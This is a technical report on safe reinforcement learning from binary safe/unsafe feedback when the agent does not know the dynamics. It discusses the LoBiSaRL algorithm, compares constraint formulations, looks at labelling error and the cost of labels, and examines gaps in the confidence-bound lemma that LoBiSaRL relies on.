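# Safe reinforcement learning from binary safety feedback when the dynamics are unknown

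## The problem and the safety requirement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Standard methods do not limit what the agent may do in pursuit of reward, which matters far more in a car than in a video game. Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that must also meet a safety requirement.

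Many methods rely on a numerical safety signal, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. In other applications the only signal is a label, "safe" or "unsafe". *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) argues that people find such labels more natural to give than numbers. Its example is a cleaning robot whose owner does not want it to roll off a staircase, run over electrical cords or vacuum up possessions. The owner can easily judge whether a move was acceptable, but would find it harder to rate its safety with a number.

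The problem becomes harder still if the agent does not know how its actions change the world and has no policy it can trust from every state. In *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) address this case with an algorithm called LoBiSaRL (Long-term Binary-feedback Safe RL). Their formulation is a useful starting point because they specify what is available to the agent.

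### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends at random on the current state and action. A constrained MDP adds a safety requirement. Wachi and colleagues write theirs as a list of seven items, (S, A, P, T, r, g, s_1). Consider a self-driving car on a road that ends at a wall, with a decision every tenth of a second:

- S is the set of states. A state s records the car's speed and its distance from the wall.
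- A is the set of actions: brake, hold the speed, accelerate.
- P gives, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. The outcome is random because grip, wind and the response of the brakes vary.
- T is the fixed number of steps in an episode, which is one run from start to finish.
- r(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, a number between 0 and 1. Here it could measure the ground covered.
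- g(s,a) is the binary safety label: 1 for safe, 0 for unsafe. Here it is 0 if the car hits the wall during the step.
- s_1 is the state in which every episode begins.

A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each state. At step t the agent is in state s_t, takes the action a_t = π(s_t), and receives the reward, the label and the next state. The agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over the episode among those that meet the safety requirement.

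The agent knows the possible states and actions, the length of the episode and, in the basic version, how the reward works. It does not know P, so it cannot calculate where the car will be two seconds from now. It also does not know g in advance and learns about safety only from labels, which do not show how close the agent came to being unsafe. For example, a car that stops two centimetres from the wall gets the same label, 1, as a car that stops twenty metres away. The safety requirement applies during learning as well as afterwards, so the agent cannot find the wall by driving into it.

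### Four ways to state the requirement

When outcomes are random, safety can be defined in several ways. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common formulations, and other work adds measures of risk. Four are enough to show how they differ. Let N be the number of unsafe actions in an episode, which equals the total cost when each unsafe action has a cost of 1 and each safe action a cost of 0.

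A limit on expected total cost bounds the average of N over many episodes:

E[N] ≤ ξ

More general versions allow any cost between 0 and 1 and give later steps less weight. The survey describes this as one of the most popular formulations, largely because total cost has the same mathematical structure as total reward. An algorithm can therefore subtract a multiple of the total cost from the total reward and optimise the difference with familiar tools.

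A limit on tail risk looks at the bad episodes alone. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the total cost. At level α, CVaR is the average cost in the worst 1 − α share of episodes. At α = 0.95 it is the average over the worst 5%. The usual formula, together with the limit β, is

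CVaR_α(N) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(N − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) } ≤ β

The number ν that attains the minimum marks where the tail begins, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it.

The instantaneous constraint concerns the current action only:

Pr{ g(s_t, a_t) = 1 } ≥ 1 − δ

The survey links constraints of this step-by-step type to planetary exploration and medical treatment, where every single step has to be acceptable.

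The long-term constraint, which LoBiSaRL has to satisfy at every step t, covers all the remaining actions at once:

Pr{ g(s_τ, a_τ) = 1 for every τ from t to T } ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the failure probability, the accepted chance that some action is unsafe. Setting δ to zero would require certainty, which Wachi and colleagues consider extremely difficult to guarantee while both the transitions and the safety function are unknown. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which limits the chance of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon, notes that in some systems no policy is safe with certainty. A requirement with δ = 0 would have no solution in those systems.

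### How the requirements relate

Three invented cars show how far apart these requirements can be. Each takes 100 actions per episode.

| Behaviour | Expected number of unsafe actions | CVaR at α = 0.95 | Chance of any unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe action in every episode | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Ten unsafe actions in 4% of episodes, none in the others | 0.4 | 8 | 4% |
| All 100 actions unsafe in 5% of episodes, none in the others | 5 | 100 | 5% |

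A CVaR limit of 1 accepts the car that errs in every episode and rejects the other two, whereas a long-term constraint with δ = 5% does the reverse. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object that a policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost while violating safety in every episode, as long as the total stays below the threshold. Such a limit is the wrong test for driving, where even one collision is unacceptable.

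The objection loses its force if the threshold is small enough. Whenever an episode contains an unsafe action, N is at least 1. The average of N therefore cannot be smaller than the share of episodes that contain one:

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

By Markov's inequality, if the expected number of unsafe actions is at most δ, the chance of any unsafe action is also at most δ, so the long-term constraint holds from the start of the episode. The survey reaches the same result by adding the probabilities of failure at each step, since the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances.

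The converse is much weaker. N can be as large as T, so a chance of at most δ guarantees only that

E[N] ≤ δT

The third car in the table reaches this limit, with 5 expected unsafe actions (5% of 100). A tight limit on expected cost is thus sufficient for long-term safety but not necessary, since it also rules out policies that the long-term constraint would allow. With δ = 5%, the second car passes the long-term test at 4%, but its expected total of 0.4 is eight times what the tight limit allows.

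A CVaR of at most δ also implies long-term safety, because the average over the worst episodes is never below the average over all of them. Any CVaR limit β below 1 keeps the chance of an unsafe action to at most β(1 − α), which is 2.5% for α = 0.95 and β = 0.5. A limit of 1 or more gives no such guarantee, as the first car shows.

Chen and colleagues bound the reward an agent loses by using the stricter limit on expected cost in place of the long-term constraint. They number the steps from 0 to T and assume that the agent's policy class can represent any policy. The best reward under the long-term constraint then exceeds the best reward under the stricter limit by at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ measures how quickly the attainable reward grows as the safety limit loosens. The gap is zero at δ = 0, where both requirements forbid every unsafe action. The gap is harder to judge for small positive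 δ, because λ depends on δ and is large where safety is hard to achieve.

Discounting can weaken the safety guarantee. Many algorithms multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so a late collision counts for less than an early one. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) found that discounting works better in their robot experiments. They scale the limit down by the average discount weight and show that the chance of failure can then be as high as δ times the average of γ^(−t) over the episode. For 100 steps and γ = 0.99, that average is about 1.7, so a nominal 5% chance of failure can become 8.6%. A tighter limit restores the 5% guarantee but makes the learned behavior more cautious.

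Expected totals are popular partly because they are convenient. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by following the slope of the objective and the constraint, and for a long time researchers had no ready formula for the slope of a probability over a whole episode. Chen and colleagues supplied one in earlier work, and the formula of Mestres and colleagues covers both expected totals and whole-episode probabilities. Researchers now have less reason to accept a requirement that fits the application badly.

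### Why a safe next action is not enough

An episode is safe if every action is safe when the agent takes it. But an agent that satisfies this instantaneous constraint at one step may still reach a state where no action is safe, so checking the constraint one step at a time does not ensure long-term safety.

Suppose the car is 50 m from the wall, travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance, v²/(2b) for speed v and braking deceleration b, is about 77 m, so a collision is already certain. Even with full braking from 50 m, the car would hit the wall at about 59 km/h. It could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 80 km/h or less. Yet if it drives on at the same speed for the next tenth of a second, it covers 2.8 m and hits nothing, so the label is 1 and the instantaneous constraint holds.

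The mistake happened earlier, when the car passed the 77 m mark without braking, and no label recorded it. If the car holds its speed from that mark, it collects 27 more "safe" labels before the label that marks the crash. Wachi and colleagues make the same point with a more extreme example, a Formula 1 driver travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall.

Researchers have several names for such states, and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even the term "safe states" is used inconsistently in the literature. That paper calls a state viable if the agent can keep the system safe indefinitely from there, and unviable otherwise. Its example is a car on a slope whose engine is too weak to climb back up. The car has not crashed, but every sequence of controls ends in a crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls a state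 irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but leads to one whatever the agent does. It also assumes that the violation follows within a fixed number of steps, so a planner that looks that far ahead can avoid violations. For the car at 100 km/h, the planner would have to look about 56 steps ahead, since a car that brakes fully from just inside the 77 m mark can take up to 5.6 seconds to crash.

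Looking ahead requires a model of the dynamics, which the agent lacks. Random transitions also make it harder to separate viable states from unviable ones. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) defines potentially unsafe states by working backwards from the end of the episode. A state is potentially unsafe if it is already unsafe, or if every available action has a positive probability of leading to a potentially unsafe state at the next step. Applying this definition requires knowing the set of possible next states for every action. The definition is also strict. If every action carried a one-in-a-million risk of brake failure, every state on the road would be potentially unsafe at some point before the end of the episode. The long-term constraint avoids this by requiring safety only with probability at least 1 − δ.

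An instantaneous constraint that held with probability one at every step would be equivalent to a long-term constraint with δ = 0. The two come apart for an agent that checks only the action in front of it, because such an agent can satisfy the constraint today in a way that makes it impossible to satisfy tomorrow. (A small risk at each step also adds up over an episode, even if safe actions never run out.)

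### Two readings of "unsafe"

Like this report so far, much of the literature treats the label g(s,a) as a property of the state and the action. In the model of Bennett and colleagues, each state-action pair is permanently safe or unsafe, and the person who labels them never errs. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) likewise assumes a hidden function that assigns 1 or 0 to each state.

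On the other reading, "unsafe" is a random event. The pair (s,a) determines only the probability of a safe label, so the same action in the same state may turn out safe one time and unsafe the next. Wachi and colleagues start from the fixed reading, with g as a function from state-action pairs to {0, 1}, but then move to the random one. In their statistical model, the expected value of the label equals a probability that depends on the pair, and they treat the labels as random draws in the proof of their main theorem.

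If safety is a fixed property and the labels are free of error, one "safe" label proves that a state-action pair is safe, and the agent can keep taking that action in that state. The probability in the long-term constraint then reflects only uncertainty about which states the car will reach. If safety is a random event, even a hundred "safe" labels for the same pair show only that the risk is probably low, not that it is zero. The constraint then has to account for randomness in both the labels and the transitions. LoBiSaRL uses the logistic function to turn a safety score into a probability, so no action is ever certain to be safe.

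Which reading is right depends partly on what the state includes. Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h brakes 30 m from the wall. On dry asphalt it needs 28 m and always stops in time, but on a wet road it does not. If the state includes the road's condition, safety is close to a fixed property of the state-action pair. Otherwise, the same pair is sometimes safe and sometimes not, and only a probability describes its safety correctly.

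Labelling errors make it harder to infer harm from the labels. Suppose 90% of the labels for some action are "safe". The action might cause harm one time in ten, or it might be harmless and the labeller wrong one time in ten. The labels look the same in both cases, but the first action is unacceptable in most applications and the second is fine. A guarantee about labels is therefore a guarantee about harm only if the labels are correct. LoBiSaRL treats the labels as random, and its agent accepts an action if the probability of a safe label is high enough.

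### Why the agent needs prior knowledge

An agent that starts with no information about safety cannot meet any of these requirements. Suppose it has four actions in the initial state and no data. Any rule it follows, even a random one, gives at least one of them a probability of 25% or less. If that action is the only safe one, the first step is unsafe with a probability of at least 75%, and the agent has no evidence to rule this case out. More data would help, but the agent has to act to get it. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable.

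*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) concludes that an agent cannot guarantee the safety of its first step or any later one without some prior knowledge, such as a safe set or knowledge of the dynamics. The paper assumes an initial set of safe state-action pairs within which the agent can move around without getting stuck. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) also begins from a given safe set, then adds states that it infers to be safe and from which the agent can return.

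Knowledge of the dynamics is another option. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that engineers often have an approximate model of a robot's motion, while the safety constraints are specific to the task and hard to write down, partly because long-term requirements are difficult to foresee. Bennett and colleagues assume a policy that always takes safe actions. For the cleaning robot, this can be as simple as not moving, but a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall has no safe action available.

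LoBiSaRL requires a conservative policy that keeps each change of state small, but it does not assume that this policy is safe everywhere. Instead, it assumes that similar states and actions have similar safety scores. These assumptions are not enough to show that the first action is safe. For example, a car that creeps forward is in danger if it starts with its bumper against the wall. The agent therefore also needs to know how safe the conservative action is in the initial state.

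## Collecting safe and unsafe labels

Prior knowledge lets the agent take its first steps safely. To explore further, it needs safety labels, which may come from a sensor, a person or a program. Each label gives the agent little information, and safe labels, which are the most common, give it the least.

### What one label reveals

A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, and only if the agent considered both values equally likely beforehand. If the agent expects an unsafe label with probability p, the average information in bits is

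H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A safety label carries an average of 1 bit of information when the probability p that the action is unsafe is 0.5, but only about 0.011 bits when p = 0.001. An agent that keeps to very safe actions, with p = 0.001, therefore needs almost 90 labels to learn as much as it would from one label for an action that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

Unlike a binary label, a numeric measurement would show the margin by which a state is safe or unsafe. Bennett and colleagues give an example with states on a line, a single action and a safety function that they assume to be linear. The agent has binary labels from two clusters of states, one safe and one unsafe, and the boundary could lie anywhere between them. The states in between form the region of disagreement, where some safety functions that fit the labels classify a state as safe and others classify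 it as unsafe. If the agent receives numbers instead, it can fit a straight line and estimate where the line crosses zero. At 95% confidence, the region of disagreement shrinks to a narrow band around the crossing, even though the numbers contain noise and the binary labels don't.

### A boundary on a line

Suppose the states are numbers between 0 and 1. Every state up to an unknown boundary θ is safe and every state beyond it is unsafe. The agent has two error-free labels, "safe" for 0.4 and "unsafe" for 0.9, so θ is at least 0.4 and less than 0.9.

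The two labels do not determine whether 0.41 is safe. They fit both θ = 0.405, which would make it unsafe, and θ = 0.8, which would make it safe. More labels from states below 0.4 would not help, because those states are safe under either value. An agent that enters only states it can prove safe will therefore never get past 0.4, however many noise-free labels it collects.

With numbers it could. Suppose the agent can measure θ − s, its distance from the boundary, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.05. If 25 measurements at 0.4 average 0.2, then θ lies between 0.58 and 0.62 with 95% confidence, and the agent can move to 0.58 without ever having been beyond 0.4. (The calculation assumes that the agent knows how the measured value changes with the state. If it has to estimate that too, it needs measurements from several states.)

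An agent with binary labels can get past 0.4 in three ways. It can ask about a state without acting in it, estimate the state's margin from how often labels are unsafe, or accept some failures.

Without acting, the agent asks whether the midpoint, 0.65, is safe and keeps the half of the interval that must contain θ. If θ is 0.6, the answer is "unsafe" and the next question is about 0.525. Each answer halves the interval, so its width is 0.5/2ⁿ after n questions, or about 0.001 after nine.

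This requires someone who can judge a state the agent has never entered. Bennett and colleagues' labeller answers only about states the agent has already observed, since a state may be a camera image and the agent cannot produce an image of a room it has not seen. In an observed state, the agent may ask about any action, including those it has not tried, though their algorithm, SABRE, asks only about actions in the region of disagreement. Halving therefore works better for something the agent controls, such as how fast a robot drives towards a doorway, than for unexplored places. In LoBiSaRL, the agent receives a label only after it acts, so it cannot ask in advance.

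**Estimating the margin from label frequencies.** If unsafe labels occur at random, the agent can estimate its safety margin from how often they occur. Suppose one label in 1,000 is unsafe at state 0.2, one in 100 at 0.3 and one in ten at 0.4. The agent can infer that 0.5 is probably worse, although it has never been there. Without noise, all three states would have been labeled safe, and the agent would have had no such warning. LoBiSaRL takes this approach by fitting a statistical model to the labels. The approach works only if the safety function has some regularity, because without it, as Wachi and colleagues note, an agent cannot foresee danger.

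The estimate improves slowly where the agent most wants to be. If an action is safe with probability 0.999, the chance that 1,000 labels contain no unsafe one is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If an agent has tried a state-action pair about 1,000 times and every label was safe, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 0.3% per action. Over 100 independent actions, a 0.3% risk per action gives a 26% chance of at least one failure. To keep that chance to 5%, the risk per action must be no more than about 0.05%, and showing this for a single state-action pair takes about 5,800 labels, all safe. A model that pools labels from similar states and actions needs fewer for each pair, but its estimates are reliable only if the risks really are similar.

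*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds a similar weakness when an agent learns rewards from one binary label per segment of several steps. The paper's bound on the reward lost during learning contains a term that grows exponentially with segment length. This term arises because the logistic curve is almost flat at its ends, where large differences in the underlying score barely change the probability of either label.

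The agent could accept some risk of failure and step to 0.41 to find out whether it is safe. If it assumes that all values of θ between 0.4 and 0.9 are equally likely, a move to state s fails with probability (s − 0.4)/0.5, which is 2% for 0.41. If its total failure probability is limited to 5%, it can get as far as 0.425. If the limit is 5% per episode instead, it can keep advancing, but after 14 episodes at that limit, the chance that it has failed at least once is just over half. The labels also don't support the assumption that all values of θ are equally likely. If the boundary is more likely to lie near 0.4, the first step is riskier than the agent's 2% estimate.

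### Sensors, reviewers and monitors

Sensors label every action immediately. Reading the bumper switch on a cleaning robot costs almost nothing, which suits an agent that needs thousands of labels. Unsafe labels are more expensive, because if the only sign of danger is a fall down the stairs, each fall may destroy a robot. Sensors also miss harms they were not built to detect, so a robot with only a bumper switch can run over a power cord and still receive the label "safe". Even a correct crash label may come too late to identify the mistake, as with the car that failed to brake at the 77 m mark.

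After a driving episode, human reviewers can look at all of it and mark the moment when the car should have braked. The agent then learns that failing to brake in time is itself unsafe. Bennett and colleagues collect labels between episodes, since an agent may have to act without waiting for a person. But the agent may then repeat the same unsafe action until the episode ends, because it does not yet have the labels.

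The cost of human labels depends on how much a reviewer has to watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues paid contractors to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. They estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. At that rate, the 5,800 labels needed to certify one action in one state would take almost six hours, while nine halving questions would take less than a minute. Human reviewers are therefore much better suited to answering well-chosen questions than to providing enough labels to estimate frequencies.

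Very short clips are an inefficient use of raters' time, however, because raters need time just to understand the situation, as Christiano and colleagues found. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) therefore shows the reviewer a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode, before asking for labels on its parts or on the whole. In one comparison, this method needed an average of 1,950 queries.

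Automatic monitors are programs that classify behaviour, either by a fixed rule or with a trained model. They can work during an episode or after it, and some can assess a proposed action before the agent takes it. Chirra and colleagues point out that a safety measure for driving has to account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, which can require too much computation to be practical in a detailed simulator. If a monitor computes a number, such as the distance to the nearest car, the agent should receive that number, because reducing it to "safe" or "unsafe" discards the safety margin for no benefit.

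A monitor with a fixed rule also repeats its mistakes, so querying it five times is no better than querying it once. Its designers can at least choose which mistakes it tends to make. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares an automatic judge of chatbot answers with three human annotators, who each labelled 76 answers that the judge had classed as safe and 76 that it had classed as unsafe. Each annotator called at most three of the first group unsafe, but between five and 15 of the second group safe. The judge was stricter than the annotators, which is the better way for a safety monitor to err. The annotators were three of the paper's authors, so the comparison was not independent.

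### When an unsafe action gets the label "safe"

Labelling an unsafe state safe is the more dangerous error. Suppose θ is 0.6 and the reviewer wrongly calls 0.65 safe. The halving search then queries only states above 0.65, and the reviewer labels all eight remaining queries unsafe. The search ends just above 0.65, so the agent treats the unsafe states between 0.6 and 0.65 as safe. If the reviewer instead wrongly calls 0.525 unsafe, the agent loses access to some safe states but does not enter an unsafe one.

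If θ is equally likely to lie anywhere in the interval, the probability of eight "unsafe" answers in a row is only 1 in 256. Such a run is therefore a clue to the first mistake, and the agent has good reason to ask about 0.65 again.

Even modest error rates matter when every answer affects the result. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in nine answers is 61%. Taking the majority of three independent reviewers on each question lowers this to 23%. Using five reviewers lowers it to 7% but requires 45 answers. Reviewers who share a misunderstanding do not make independent errors, so a majority vote may not correct them. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which collects safety labels for requests that combine text and images, shows one way to look for shared errors. Its adjudication covered 4,032 disagreements between two annotators, along with 932 cases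 in which the annotators agreed but a separate model assessment differed.

False "safe" labels also undermine formal guarantees. SABRE keeps only the safety functions that fit every label, so one such error eliminates the true function, and the agent may then treat an unsafe action as proven safe and take it. Chirra and colleagues show that a policy that is safe under their inferred costs is also safe under the true costs, but their argument assumes that no segment the reviewer labelled safe contains an unsafe state.

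For an agent that works with frequencies, let p be the true probability that an action is unsafe. Let m be the chance that the labeller misses an unsafe event, and f the chance of a false alarm on a safe one. The rate of unsafe labels is then

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If the labeller misses 20% of unsafe actions (m = 20%) and raises no false alarms, a true risk of 1% looks like 0.8%. Missed labels also loosen the long-term constraint, because if at most a share δ of episodes contain an unsafe label, up to δ/(1 − m) can contain an unsafe action. A nominal limit of 5% then allows up to 6.25%. The correction is useless for a kind of harm that the labeller never recognises, because m is then 1.

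False alarms cause the opposite problem. With f = 1% and m = 0, an action whose true risk is 0.1% produces unsafe labels 1.1% of the time. An agent that requires 99.9% safe labels would reject every action, including this one. The agent could solve the equation for p only if it knew f very precisely, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in f is as large as the risk itself.

Human judgements of text suggest this concern is realistic. *BabelSafe* (2026) had ten people per text judge whether it broke a given safety rule. Their individual answers matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time on average, and only 72.6% for chatbot responses. A language model had produced the dataset's labels, so some of the mismatches may be its errors. Judging whether a robot hit a wall is also easier than judging a text. But for safety questions that call for judgement, raw human labels are unlikely to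 be accurate enough to certify a risk of one in 1,000.

### Are binary labels more consistent than numbers?

Researchers often justify binary labels by saying that people find them easier to give. Chirra and colleagues add that people are less consistent when they give numbers, citing Christiano and colleagues, who found it easier for people to choose consistently between two clips than to give consistent absolute scores. "Safe" and "unsafe" are also absolute judgements, so this finding is not evidence for binary labels.

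*From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) compared two groups of crowdworkers, one giving binary feedback on a robot task and the other giving scores on a scale. The scores were less consistent than the binary feedback when the same person labelled the same data again, but they still helped learning when the researchers handled them properly. Somewhat noisy scores can therefore be more useful than consistent binary labels.

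Labels need careful handling because people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, the average score ranged from 2.30 for one rater to 3.65 for another, and the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Such differences remain in binary labels, though they are harder to see, because a stricter rater labels more actions unsafe.

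Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of this inconsistency researchers can correct. Sixteen students rated machine translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose between pairs of translations. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices. After the researchers adjusted the ratings for each person's habits and dropped the less consistent raters from both groups, agreement rose to 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for choices.

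Simple agreement rates can make binary labels look more reliable than they are. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports agreement of 93% to 98% on yes-or-no checks, but both annotators answered yes for more than 90% of the items. Two people who each said yes 95% of the time at random would agree on about 90% of items. The problem is worse for a careful agent, whose actions are nearly all safe, because two reviewers who label everything "safe" agree perfectly without detecting any unsafe actions. A better check is to include known unsafe actions and count how many the reviewers miss.

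Research on questionnaires is also inconclusive about whether more answer options make ratings more reliable. Preston and Colman (2000) describe a simulation in which agreement between raters improved as the scale grew from two points to seven, with little gain beyond that. MeasuringU's *Is a Three-Point Scale Good Enough?* summarises a 1971 experiment that gave 360 students versions of a questionnaire with between two and 19 answer options and found little difference in reliability. However, that questionnaire had 60 items, and adding up many answers can compensate for the coarseness of each one, which isn't possible with a single safety label.

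Finer labels do not always help the learning algorithm. In the simulations in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), more rating categories improved performance on a walking task, but two or three categories worked better than more on a task with a four-legged robot. A program generated those ratings. Chirra and colleagues also used program-generated labels in their experiments, and they name tests with real people as future work. According to a review cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-based learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 with anyone but themselves.

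## Estimating safety with a generalised linear model

LoBiSaRL uses a generalised linear model to estimate the safety of untried state-action pairs from labelled ones. This type of model extends linear regression to outcomes such as yes or no. The model gives every pair a safety score, and the agent acts on a cautious estimate of that score.

### From features to a safety score

The model describes each state-action pair by a list of m numbers, its features φ(s,a). The designers choose the features, and the agent can calculate them for any pair, tried or untried. For a car braking in front of a wall, a natural choice is the spare distance, meaning the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Let u be the spare distance, rescaled to run from −1 (the least the car ever has) to 1 (the most). The two features are then

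φ = (1, u) / √2

The constant 1 gives the score a baseline that does not depend on u. Dividing by √2 keeps the length of the feature vector at most 1, as Wachi and colleagues require.

The safety score is a weighted sum of the features:

f*(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w* = φ₁w₁* + … + φ_m w_m*

The weights w* are the same for all pairs, and the agent does not know them. If both weights are 1, the score rises from 0 at u = −1 to 1.41 at u = 1. The logistic link function turns the score into the probability of a safe label:

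μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A score of 0 means a 50% probability of being safe, 0.71 means 67% and 1.41 means 80%. These probabilities are far too low for a real car, but 80% is the highest that the assumptions allow in this example. LoBiSaRL assumes that the feature vector has length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most √m, so with two features no score can exceed √2 ≈ 1.41.

The agent estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, which means that it looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Given n labels g_j for pairs with features φ_j, the estimate ŵ solves

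Σ_j (g_j − μ(φ_j·ŵ)) φ_j = 0

Each term is the gap between a label and its predicted probability, multiplied by the features. Suppose the agent has 100 labels for the car at each end of the range, with 80 safe at u = 1 and 50 safe at u = −1. The solution matches these shares exactly, with fitted scores of log 4 ≈ 1.39 at u = 1 and 0 at u = −1. At u = 0, where the agent has no labels, the score is halfway between these, at 0.69, so the predicted probability of a safe label is 67%.

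### The lower confidence bound

How far the agent can trust a fitted score depends on where its labels come from. The design matrix records this:

W = Σ_j φ_j φ_jᵀ

The uncertainty about a pair's score is proportional to the length of its features in the norm of W⁻¹,

‖φ‖_{W⁻¹} = √(φᵀ W⁻¹ φ)

which is small if the agent has many labels for pairs with similar features. The lower confidence bound that LoBiSaRL derives from the model is

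ℓ(s,a) = φ(s,a)·ŵ − β‖φ(s,a)‖_{W⁻¹}, with β = (3σ/ξ) √log(3/Δ)

If the bound ℓ(s,a) is at least the threshold z, the agent can treat the action as safe enough for the current step. Here Δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and σ is a limit on the noise in the labels. Setting σ = 1/2 is enough for labels that are 0 or 1.

The remaining quantity, ξ, is the smallest slope of the link function. The agent uses the labels to estimate probabilities and must convert these to scores, so the slope determines how much an error in the probability changes the score. The slope of the logistic curve is μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25 at a score of 0. There, an error of one percentage point in the probability shifts the score by 0.04. Where the slope is 0.075, the same error shifts the score by 0.13. The agent does not know which part of the curve its actions lie on, so β uses the smallest slope for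 any features of length up to 1 and any weights within a distance of 1 from w*. With two features, such weights have a length of at most √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41, and the slope at a score of 2.41 is about 0.075.

With σ = 1/2 and Δ = 0.05, β is therefore about 40. If half of the labels come from each end of the range, W is n/2 times the identity matrix, and the half-width of the confidence interval at either end is

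β‖φ‖_{W⁻¹} ≈ 40 √(2/n)

A half-width of 0.5 takes about 13,000 labels. At a fitted score of 1.39, the lower bound on the probability of a safe label would then be 71%. With the 200 labels from the example, the half-width is 4 and the lower bound is 7%, which is weaker than the 20% that the limit on the weights guarantees without any data.

A textbook 95% interval for the same 200 labels is 1.39 ± 0.49. It needs so few labels because it uses the slope at the estimate, whereas LoBiSaRL assumes the worst slope. The interval is approximate and applies only to a single analysis of a dataset whose size the analyst fixed in advance.

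The figure of 13,000 assumes evenly spread labels, which a careful agent is unlikely to have. Suppose the car stays well away from the wall and collects half of its labels at u = 1 and half at u = 0.8. It then needs about 6,500 labels to reach a half-width of 0.5 for u = 0.9, in the middle of its data, but 65,000 for u = 0.6 and 2.3 million for u = −1, so the bound is weakest for the actions the agent has avoided. Adding features also increases the number of labels needed, even when they are evenly spread, because more features allow longer weight vectors and hence smaller slopes. With ten features, ξ falls to 0.015, β rises to about 200, and a half-width of 0.5 requires 1.6 million labels.

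### Conditions missing from LoBiSaRL's lemma

Wachi and colleagues base the bound on Theorem 1 of Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*. A contextual bandit is a simpler decision problem in which each action earns a reward but has no effect on later states. The formula for β is the same, but the theorem applies only if the labels are independent once the features are given, and if the data cover every direction of the feature space well enough. The second condition is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of W, which measures the evidence in the direction the agent knows least about:

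λ_min(W) ≥ (512 M²σ²/ξ⁴) (m² + log(3/Δ))

M is an upper bound on the curvature of the link function, and Li and colleagues use 1/4 for the logistic curve. In the car example, the theorem applies only once the smallest eigenvalue reaches about 2 million. This eigenvalue is n/2 for evenly spread features, so the theorem applies only with about 4 million labels or more. The half-width is then below 0.03, so the theorem doesn't support the claim that 13,000 labels give a half-width of 0.5.

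Part of the requirement comes from a loose bound on the logistic curve's curvature. The curvature never exceeds about 0.096, and using that value lowers the number of labels to about 600,000. The rest comes from the proof, in which Li and colleagues approximate the link function by a straight line near the true weights and need plenty of data in every direction to keep the approximation error small.

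LoBiSaRL's Lemma 1 leaves out the eigenvalue condition. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021), an earlier paper with the same first author, states it in full in the corresponding lemma for the algorithm SPO-LF, which assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state. In LoBiSaRL's experiment, the model starts from 10 labels and the agent gains 50 per episode. Even with two features and evenly spread data, the agent would need 4 million labels, which would take about 80,000 episodes to collect. If its data were clustered like those of the cautious car, it would need more than 700 million labels.

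Some agents might never meet the condition. Li and colleagues cite an example from time-series analysis in which the smallest eigenvalue grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations, and similarly slow growth could occur for an agent that settles into a routine. Their algorithms start with a phase of random actions to get varied features, which a safe agent cannot do.

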